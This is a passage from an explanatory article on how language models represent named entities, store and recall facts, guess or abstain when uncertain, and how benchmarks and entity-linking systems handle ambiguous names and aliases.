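Researchers have since found similar mechanisms in newer models. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, early attention heads merge a name into its last token and later heads extract its attributes. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, can also recall two facts in sequence. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. An internal representation of Texas appears first and then leads to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the answer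 changed to "Sacramento".

### Entity links inside the model

A model recalls facts about an entity starting from the vector at the end of the entity's name. If that vector depended only on spelling, the model would recall the same attributes for Jordan the country and Jordan the basketball player. To have something like its own entity links, a model would need different vectors for entities that share a name and matching vectors for aliases of the same entity.

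Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, measured how well five models keep mentions of the same entity together and mentions of different entities apart: GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. They took the vectors of many mentions whose correct entities were known and grouped them around each entity's average vector. *Purity* is the share of mentions in a group that refer to the group's entity, and *inverse purity* is the share of an entity's mentions that land in its group. They combined the two in an F1 score, 2PI / (P + I), so a purity P of 0.9 and an inverse purity I of 0.6 give 0.72.

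The models' overall scores were between 0.8 and 0.9 on names of varying ambiguity, and between 0.66 and 0.8 on entities whose aliases varied in similarity. The two ranges are not directly comparable because they come from different groupings of the data. Mentions of different entities with the same name separate as the layers take in context. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together before the first layer and clearly apart by layer 8. Over the same layers, the model's score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 to 0.87. The model did worse on aliases that look nothing alike, scoring only 0.5 on the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés.

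The test favored the models. Before grouping the vectors, Sakata and colleagues reduced them to 20 dimensions with a method that uses the correct labels to separate the entities as well as possible. The scores therefore show that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Still, conventional word vectors, which are the same in every context, did much worse after the same reduction. The researchers also left out entities with fewer than five mentions, which excluded part of the long tail.

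They also fed each sentence to the model twice and took the name's vector from the second copy, where it could draw on the whole sentence. When a model reads "Jordan plays for Chicago" only once, it processes "Jordan" without access to the words that follow. Unless earlier text makes clear which Jordan is meant, the model can work that out only at later tokens.

Another test is whether the vector of a name's last token identifies the whole name. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) took this vector from names in news texts, such as "Eiffel tower". They gave it to the same model without the text, together with a trained vector that prompts the model to write out the name. The best models reproduced up to 65 percent of the names exactly, compared with 9 percent of random three-token sequences.

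The last token alone, before any layer had processed it, was enough to reproduce 33 percent of the names, and the layers roughly doubled that to 65 percent. How often a name occurs in training text mattered more than how many tokens it has. For a frequent name, the last vector often works almost like a single word in the vocabulary, while for rarer names the model relies more on the surrounding text. Given that text as well, Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, reproduced 93 percent of the names.

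Morand and colleagues got better reconstructions by averaging the vectors of all of a name's tokens than by using the last token's vector alone, which counts against the common assumption that the last token's vector contains the whole entity. But averaging gave worse results when they tried to derive a landmark's country from its vector. The last token's vector apparently holds more of the facts about the landmark and less of its spelling, which fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall.

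### Entity cells

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for something closer to a database identifier: a single neuron for each entity. They call such neurons *entity cells*, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell for one particular person. They searched seven models from five families for the cells of 200 popular entities, using phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each neuron, they calculated how far its activation at the end of the name was from its usual level, in standard deviations (z), and ranked the neurons by

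S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron scores high if it responds strongly and consistently to the entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese open model with 28 layers, the highest-scoring neuron was in the first six layers for 99 percent of the entities.

To test whether these neurons matter for recall, the researchers reversed and amplified the activation of the neuron for Barack Obama. The model's score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed an automated version of this test. The researchers then replaced names with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave X an average entity vector plus the activation of one entity's neuron or a few of its top neurons. For questions the model could answer when given the real name, its top five predictions included a right answer in 63 percent of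 cases. With another entity's neuron, or none, the rate was 2 percent.

Different forms of an entity's name usually had the same top neuron, including misspellings of "Barack Obama", "FBI" and its full form, and "Paris" in several scripts. Further training of Qwen2.5 as a chat assistant left the top neuron unchanged for 190 of the 200 entities. The alias results are the strongest evidence so far that a model can connect different names for an entity to one internal representation without seeing an identifier.

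It is much weaker in other model families:

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test (of 200) | Of these, passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In the four models outside the Qwen family, altered names led to the same top neuron only 30 to 50 percent of the time. Even for Qwen2.5, the activation results are somewhat inflated because Yona and colleagues chose the best of nine activation strengths for each entity. They also scored only the first token of each answer.

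The cells may also respond partly to the last word of a name rather than to one entity. In the study's list, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same cell, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. Both names in each pair end in the same word. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Mexico and New Mexico have different cells. The search phrases also contained nothing to distinguish two entities with the same name, so the study tested aliases but not ambiguity, and a database identifier has to handle both.

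An entity's representation could also be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for *features*, directions in the space of vectors that correspond to something recognizable. Anthropic extracted millions of them from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier model, including features for San Francisco and the chemist Rosalind Franklin. These features responded to the entity's name or description in many languages, and even to images of it, so they were not just detecting spelling.

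### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Some features indicate whether a name is familiar to the model, regardless of the entity. Ferrando and colleagues found these features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 using *sparse autoencoders*, small additional networks that approximate each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

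They then looked for directions that were active for one group and not the other. The best ones separated the groups for all four kinds of entity and appeared in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma 2, one direction was active for "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and another for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

These signals affect *abstention*, which means declining to answer or admitting not to know. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 100 questions about unknown entities. When they added the "unknown" direction to the vectors of the name and of the tokens that end the question, the model declined almost every time. It even declined to answer about a famous basketball player. Removing the direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Adding a vector about twice as long as the model's own is a drastic intervention,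 but they also tested random directions of the same strength for comparison. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama.

The researchers found these directions in the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions, so the later training apparently used an existing signal. The signal also affects recall. Attention heads that extract attributes attend less to unknown names, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to known names.

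Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. A group of features that leads the model to respond that it lacks information is active unless something suppresses it. A familiar name like Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress this default and let the model answer. With an unfamiliar name like Michael Batkin, the "known entity" features stay inactive and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated these features, the model consistently answered that Batkin plays chess. This is a *hallucination*, a false or unsupported statement presented as fact.

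The same error can occur without intervention when the model has seen a name often enough to recognize it but has learned almost nothing else about the person. The "known entity" features then suppress the default, and the model answers anyway. Relation heads like those Chughtai and colleagues describe may make such an answer sound plausible, since they promote typical answers to the question even when the name supplies none. A shared name could have a similar effect. If someone asks where Michael Jordan the computer scientist went to school, the athlete's fame may be enough to activate the "known entity" features. None of these studies tested this, and Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

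A signal that the model recognizes a name is therefore a poor substitute for a signal that it knows a particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues found some evidence of the second kind of signal in Gemma chat models. In the smaller model, they found a direction whose activation just before the answer began helped distinguish wrong answers from right ones. It scored 73 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100. The same direction also responds to phrases such as "remains under investigation" in ordinary text.

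## When recall fails: stored facts, missing facts and guesses

Suppose someone asks a model who played bass when the Scottish band Love and Money formed, and the model names the guitarist. It may never have encoded the bassist's name, or it may have encoded the name but fail to recall it for this question. Either way, the wrong answer is also a guess, because the model could have said that it did not know. An ordinary test marks the answer wrong without showing the cause, although the remedies differ. A missing fact requires a larger model or more training data, while a stored fact that the model cannot recall requires better methods of recall. Guessing depends on whether training and testing reward the model for saying that it does not know.

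### Ten questions about one fact

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) used a test called WikiProfile to separate missing facts from unreachable ones. The test contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten questions about each fact. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the facts and wrote the questions. The researchers dropped a fact if a web search suggested that any of its questions was ambiguous or had several right answers.

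Two questions measure encoding. Both give the model the start of the Wikipedia paragraph, typically about 100 words, without the answer. In one, the text breaks off at "along with bassist", and the model must continue it. In the other, a question about the bassist replaces the unfinished sentence. Four more questions measure recall without the paragraph. Two *direct* questions ask for the bassist, following the order of the Wikipedia text, and two *reverse* questions ask which band Paterson formed. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

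Each model answered every question eight times. With c correct and i incorrect answers, the grade for a question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

which leaves out refusals and answers too vague to judge. A model has *encoded* a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions. It *knows* the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. Suppose a model continues the paragraph correctly seven times out of eight, answers the direct questions correctly six and seven times, and the reverse questions five and three times. The fact counts as encoded but not known, because the lowest grade is only 0.375.

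The researchers asked the recall questions with and without *thinking*, which is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. They measured encoding only without thinking, so that a model could not reason its way to a fact it had not stored. The table gives the results for six of the 13 models, all from 2025, as percentages of facts:

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, not recalled even with thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled directly |
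|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

(The rows add up to slightly less than 100 because thinking occasionally produced a fact that the model had not encoded.)

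Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98 percent of the facts and GPT-5 95 percent. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26 percent of all facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34 percent (the paper's introduction gives the range as 25 to 33). Greater size helped mainly with encoding. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85 to 23 percent, while the share encoded but not recalled even with thinking rose from 13 to 32 percent.

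### Rare entities

Kandpal and colleagues showed that models do badly on rarely mentioned facts, but not whether the models fail to store these facts or fail to recall them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the popular facts and 94.5 percent of the rare ones. When it answered without thinking, it recalled 84.6 percent of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3 percent of the rare facts it had stored. Small models, such as the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, still stored a much smaller share of the rare facts than of the popular ones.

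When a strong model fails to recall a rare fact from Wikipedia, it more often has stored the fact but can't retrieve it than never stored it. Rare facts probably appear in few different wordings, and Allen-Zhu and Li used invented biographies to show that a model can memorise such text without being able to answer questions about it.

### The reversal curse

Recall also depends on the direction of the question. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When given the description and tested on the name, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

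The researchers found a similar asymmetry with real people. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It was right 79 percent of the time, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave it the parent from each pair and asked for the child, it was right only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, which could have lowered the second figure. But Llama 1 models, which had received no such training, were also much better at naming parents than children.

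Geva and colleagues' account of recall makes the asymmetry plausible. If a model retrieves facts from the vector at the end of a name, training on sentences about Tom Cruise can help it recall his mother from his name without helping it recall him from hers. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the problem was hard to notice because the most common facts appear in web text in both directions.

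On WikiProfile, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded when the questions were direct and 74 percent when they were reversed. When the questions were multiple-choice, the reverse ones were easier than the direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the association in both directions, and that the reversal curse is therefore a failure of recall.

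A model could pass the multiple-choice test even if it had stored each fact in only one direction. The question about Paterson's band, for example, lists "Love and Money" as an option, so the model can recall that band's bassist in the ordinary direction and see that he matches. The results still show that the weights hold the information needed to answer the reverse question, so simply storing more facts would not solve the problem. They provide little evidence about the 2023 experiment with invented celebrities, whose facts appeared in only one order, because web text may well state many of WikiProfile's facts in both orders.

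### What thinking recovers

Models trained to think recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. For facts they had not encoded, the rate was below 20 percent. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. With thinking, GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions shrank from 9 percentage points to 2, and Gemini 3 Pro's gap between popular and rare facts shrank from 21 points to 12.5.

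It is odd that thinking helps at all, because a question like "Where did Oasis play their first show?" does not require any reasoning. One possible explanation is chance, since thinking makes a model's answers more varied and so raises the odds that one of the eight is right. But models trained to think also gave the right answer more consistently, which extra variation cannot explain. (Gemma 3 models, which the researchers merely prompted to reason step by step, did become less consistent.)

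Models might also infer the answer from related facts, such as which clubs in Manchester hosted new bands. Calderon and colleagues think it more likely that the intermediate text helps the model retrieve the stored fact by recreating some of the context in which the model learned it. Their main evidence is that thinking worked much better for encoded facts. As they acknowledge, inference could produce part of the same pattern, because a model that has not encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. For reverse questions, thinking may let a model list its own options, for example by naming some Glasgow bands and checking who played bass in each.

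### Stored, or guessed from the paragraph?

The claim that the best models have encoded nearly all the facts depends on the encoding questions, and a 100-word paragraph gives a model considerable help. The paragraph about Love and Money mentions Glasgow, 1985 and three other members of the band. A model that knows a lot about Scottish pop might work out the bassist from those details, even if it had never stored the fact.

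To limit guessing, Calderon and colleagues instructed Gemini to reject facts that a reader could guess from the paragraph. The smallest Gemma 3 could complete only 14 percent of the facts, which suggests that the paragraphs do not make most answers obvious. But larger models guess better, so this figure does not limit how many facts GPT-5 might have guessed. Repetition provides stronger evidence against guessing. A model choosing between several plausible bassists would probably vary its answer, but the best models still encoded nearly all the facts when the researchers required a grade above 0.99 instead of 0.5. The most direct check would use paragraphs about events after a model's training data ended, because every correct answer would then be a guess or an inference. Calderon and colleagues do not report such a test.

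The definitions also exaggerate the gap between encoding and recall. A model needs to pass only one of two questions to have encoded a fact, but must pass all four to know it. If a model passed each question with a probability of 0.9, with or without the paragraph, and the results were independent, it would have encoded 1 − 0.1² = 99 percent of the facts but would know only 0.9⁴ = 66 percent. Those figures are not far from GPT-5's 95 and 62 percent. In practice, a model that fails one question about a fact is more likely to fail the others, which makes the effect smaller. Still, GPT-5 failed to recall 35 percent of its encoded facts under the full definition, but only 17 percent on direct questions alone.

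The sample also leaves out the most obscure subjects, because even its least-viewed pages are about subjects with their own Wikipedia article, which most people, companies and local events do not have. Developers are also likely to include Wikipedia in their training data. The 95 to 98 percent figure therefore applies to facts from the openings of encyclopedia articles, and is compatible with the evidence that a model's size limits how much it can store about obscure entities.

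### Why a base model invents birthdays

A model that lacks a fact or can't recall it could still decline to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation begins with *base models*, which have only been pre-trained. Such a model can learn spelling from its regularities, but no pattern determines a person's birthday. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear nowhere else, a *singleton rate* of 20 percent. According to an old statistical result by Alan Turing, this rate also estimates the chance that the next such statement would be about someone new, so about one in five further statements would be about people whose birthdays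 the model has never seen. A base model imitates its training text, including how often that text gives the birthdays of obscure people. When it has never seen a person's birthday, it has a 1 in 365 chance of picking the right date.

The facts that appear once are thus mainly a gauge of how many facts are missing altogether. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

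err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the model's error rate, sr is the singleton rate, |E| is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text. With a singleton rate of 0.20, 100 million examples and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18. With 1 million examples, the bound drops to 0.08. The paper's rule of thumb, that a singleton rate of 20 percent means errors on at least 20 percent of birthdays, therefore holds only approximately, and only for very large amounts of text.

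Errors are not inevitable, because δ can be large. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its probabilities are very different from those of the training text. Pre-training pushes δ toward zero, since this mismatch means the loss could still fall. Later training can raise δ again, so the bound applies only to base models.

The proof also assumes that the right answers are random, which fits birthdays better than most facts. Someone with an Icelandic surname was quite likely born in Reykjavik. An earlier version of the bound allowed for some predictability, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, by letting the chance that an unseen statement is true vary by up to a fixed factor. The singleton rate also does not account for all errors. The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026),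 points out that models often invent academic references even though most publications are mentioned several times. It suggests that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database.

### Grading that rewards guesses

Developers train models further after pre-training, partly to reduce such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models encourages guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a model that is 10 percent sure of an answer gains 0.1 points on average by giving it and nothing by abstaining, so guessing is always the better strategy. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Since developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, they tend to select for guessing.

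The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs L points, a model with confidence p can expect p − (1 − p)L points from answering. That is positive only when

p > L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50 percent confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75 percent, and a penalty of 9 above 90 percent.

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with a simple safeguard against guessing. The model answers twice, compares the two answers, and abstains if they disagree. The table shows what happened when the questions did not mention any scoring rule, in percent of questions (the wrong answers follow from the published scores):

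| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The safeguard removed a third of Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers and two thirds of the other models'. But it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the penalty, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested. With no penalty, the researchers had the safeguard pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

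This shows how a grading rule can discourage a useful safeguard, but not how much of today's guessing is due to grading. Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and incentives as causes, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that their analysis does not separate the two empirically.

### The cost of abstaining

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, concludes that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain when uncertain. Abstaining works well only if models are uncertain about the answers they get wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, doubt that they are. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence is perfectly *calibrated*, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. That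 ability, called *discrimination*, is usually measured as the probability that a random right answer receives higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the studies that Yona, Geva and Matias review, models' discrimination scores are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. The researchers simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25 percent and a discrimination score of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5 percent, they had to discard 52 percent of its right answers. With a score of 0.85, the loss was still about 28 percent, and it became negligible only at 0.95 and above.

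The results in the table above follow this pattern, since every model gave fewer right answers with the safeguard. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions even without it. Instructions to guess raised its accuracy from 37 to 46 percent, so it had been declining a good number of questions it could have answered correctly.

All of this is compatible with the argument about grading, because a penalty for errors still favors models that abstain in the right places. But a penalty alone can only reduce wrong answers by also losing some right ones. To lose fewer right answers for each error avoided, a model has to get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias instead recommend that the model give its uncertain answers but word them as uncertain. The user then still gets an answer that has, say, a 60 percent chance of being right, and knows to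 check it.

Results from 2025 on SimpleQA Verified, a version of SimpleQA by Haas and colleagues, illustrate the trade-off between getting more questions right and giving fewer wrong answers. Most leading models rarely declined a question and made many errors. The models whose answers were more reliable declined far more questions and got fewer right overall. No model did well on both reliability and the total number of correct answers.

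*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) makes the more radical objection that a model never chooses between answering and abstaining, since it only computes the next token. This is less convincing, because "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and training can make it more or less probable.

### Counting errors and abstentions separately

The testing firm Artificial Analysis released a benchmark in November 2025 that penalises wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It uses three measures:

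- *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The *hallucination rate* is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, which includes partial answers and abstentions.
- The *net score* is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100.

Here is how three imaginary models would score on 100 questions:

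| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 30 | 60% | 10/40 = 25% | 50 |
| B | 65 | 30 | 5 | 65% | 30/35 = 86% | 35 |
| C | 90 | 8 | 2 | 90% | 8/10 = 80% | 82 |

Model B is more accurate than model A but gives three times as many wrong answers, which the net score reflects. The hallucination rate is easy to misread. Model C's rate is 80 percent even though only 8 of its 98 answers are false, because the rate measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the right answer.

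When the benchmark was released, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, only slightly above zero. All but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. In October 2026, version 1.1 removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. Most models score lower on it as a result, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

The leading models nevertheless score far above zero on the harder version. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gave these results at the start of November 2026. The hallucination rate for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from Artificial Analysis (October 2026), in "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...". Figures marked with ≈ follow from the others in the row:

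| Model | Accuracy (%) | Incorrect (% of all questions) | Hallucination rate (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | ≈ 59 | ≈ 5 | 11 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | ≈ 65 | ≈ 17 | 50 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | ≈ 22 | ≈ 69 | 46 |

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent, but was not among the top three for net score. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", reported a hallucination rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Scores on the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis made public differed from scores on the private questions by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models, so there is little sign that developers have trained their models on the public ones.

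Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most right answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score because it gives far fewer wrong ones. About 7 percent of Gemini 4 Carbon's attempted answers are wrong, compared with 24 percent of Fable's. In the simulation by Yona, Geva and Matias, a similar reduction in the error rate eliminated half of the right answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon gives only about a seventh fewer right answers than Fable. This comparison is rough because the two models may not have stored the same facts, but it suggests that the best discrimination is now well above 0.71.

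Even Fable fails to answer about a third of AA-Omniscience's questions correctly. The benchmark has no counterpart to WikiProfile's encoding questions, so its scores do not show how many of these facts are missing from the weights and how many are stored but not recalled.

### Facts that are no longer true

A model can also encode a fact, recall it correctly and still be wrong, because the fact has changed. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains that models absorb outdated information with the rest of their training data, which end at a fixed *knowledge cutoff*. If the data end in March, they cannot include reports of a minister's appointment in June. Changes before the cutoff can also cause errors. If a minister held office for ten years, pages naming that person may outnumber pages naming the successor for a long time. Many of those pages, like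 the one stating that "Jordan plays for Chicago", do not give a date.

WikiProfile excludes facts that change over time, so it does not measure this kind of error. Abstention is unlikely to prevent it, because the old fact may be one of the most frequently repeated in the training text, in which case the model would probably show little uncertainty about it.

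## Ambiguous names and matching them to database entries

A model can recall a fact correctly and still answer about the wrong entity, because a name like "Jordan" can refer to several. Aliases cause the reverse problem, since one entity can have several names. A program that only compared spellings would merge entities that share a name and treat an entity with several names as several entities. *Entity linking* addresses both problems by matching each mention to an entry in a knowledge base. Both problems also arise when a language model answers a closed-book question, but the model has no entries to choose from.

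### Without a database

Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, on 49 names that belong both to a company and to something else, such as Jaguar, Apple and Amazon. They kept only names for which the models could describe both meanings when told which one was meant. Then they asked for a property that only one meaning has, such as a founding year, which fits the company Apple but not the fruit. They counted an answer as correct if the model chose the right meaning, even if it gave the wrong year.

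They also asked each model to group lists of these names by what they had in common, which showed whether it preferred to read them as companies. The table gives the percentage of answers with the right reading:

| Reading the question requires | Name alone ("Apple") | Name with its type ("company Apple") |
|---|---|---|
| The one the model prefers | 85.4 | 99.0 |
| The other one | 74.5 | 85.1 |

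The models favored the better-known meaning of a name. The company Amazon has a Wikipedia page with over 38 million views, and all six models failed when asked for the gender of "Amazon", meaning the mythical warrior. One response was that a company has no gender. The models also never interpreted "Boeing" as a person when asked for a date of birth, but they tended to interpret "Tesla", "Disney" and "Versace" correctly, where the person is better known than the company. Some of the questions are unnatural (few people call William Boeing just "Boeing"), and 49 names is a small sample. But earlier answers showed that the models could describe both meanings, so missing knowledge doesn't explain these errors.

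More recent models make a related mistake with unusual names. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected over 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from a place, an organisation, a syndrome, a mineral or a bacterium, such as the surname Adomite, which is one letter away from the mineral adamite. They asked 12 models to pick out the personal information in two-sentence snippets containing these names, including one that begins "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site".

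GPT-5 recognised 97 percent of common American first names but only 72 percent of the unusual names, and 12 percent of those that resemble minerals. GPT-5-mini did better, with 86 percent overall and 58 percent for the mineral-like names. The researchers wrote the snippets so that each name could equally well refer to a person or a thing. People struggled too. When 204 untrained volunteers were surveyed on a selection of names that models often missed, about two thirds of their answers were right. It is reasonable to read "Adomite" as a misspelt mineral, but a privacy tool that does so leaves someone's name in the document.

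### Four steps and a strong prior

An entity linker usually works in four steps:

1. It finds the mentions in a text, such as "Jordan" and "Chicago".
2. It lists candidate entries for each mention.
3. It scores each candidate by its *prior*, which is how often the name stands for that entity in general, and by how well the surrounding words fit it.
4. It links the mention to the best candidate or declares that no entry exists.

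The simplest way to combine the two parts of the score is to multiply them:

score(e) = P(e | name) × fit(context, e)

P(e | name) is the prior, which developers can estimate by counting where Wikipedia's links lead. If 90 of every 100 links with the text "Jordan" go to the country, its prior is 0.90. The fit is a number between 0 and 1. Dividing each score by the total for all candidates gives the probability of each one. The table works through three sentences with invented numbers, giving the fit first and then the score:

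| Sentence | Country (prior 0.90) | Athlete (prior 0.09) | Scientist (prior 0.01) | Linker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan borders Iraq. | 0.80 → 0.7200 | 0.02 → 0.0018 | 0.02 → 0.0002 | Country, 99.7% |
| Jordan plays for Chicago. | 0.02 → 0.0180 | 0.80 → 0.0720 | 0.02 → 0.0002 | Athlete, 80% |
| Jordan studies machine learning. | 0.02 → 0.0180 | 0.02 → 0.0018 | 0.80 → 0.0080 | Country, 65% |

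The last choice is wrong because the country's prior is 90 times higher than the scientist's, while the context fits the scientist only 40 times better. More context can reverse the result. If the next sentence mentions a professorship at Berkeley, the country's fit might drop to 0.002 and its score to 0.0018, below the scientist's.

The same calculation can strongly favor one candidate even when the correct entry is missing from the database. Suppose "Jordan fixed my bicycle" is about a mechanic who has no entry, and all three candidates fit equally badly, at 0.001. After the division, the country still gets a probability of 90 percent. A linker can detect this problem only by checking the scores before dividing them or by including "no entry" as a candidate.

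Language models can behave as if they multiplied explicit priors, although they do not. In *Select, Don't Train*, Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, lists of candidate entities for "England" in news reports. In several cases it chose the country, even though the national football team was on the list and the text clearly described a match.

### From link counts to language models

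The simplest linkers need only a dictionary that records which entities each name has stood for and how often. They are fast, but they always link a given name to the same entity, whatever the context. Keyword search uses some context by ranking entries by the words they share with the text. In the tests by Polat and colleagues, the top result of BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, was right for 66 percent of mentions on average, but for 12 percent when a more famous entity had the same or a similar name.

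BLINK, a system from 2020, compares meanings instead of words. It uses two encoders, which are networks that turn text into vectors. One encodes the mention and its surrounding text as a vector m, and the other encodes an entry's description as a vector e. Their similarity is typically the dot product m · e, and training raises it for matching pairs. The entries' vectors don't depend on the text that needs linking, so a computer can prepare millions of them in advance, then search for those nearest to m to make a shortlist. Another network then takes the mention's text and a candidate's description together as input, which allows a closer comparison but requires a separate run for every candidate. BLINK can link to an entity that has a description even if the training data contains no examples of it. Even so, it has trouble with the long tail, according to Li, Galimov and colleagues (2025)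 in *Leveraging the Power of Large Language Models in Entity Linking*.

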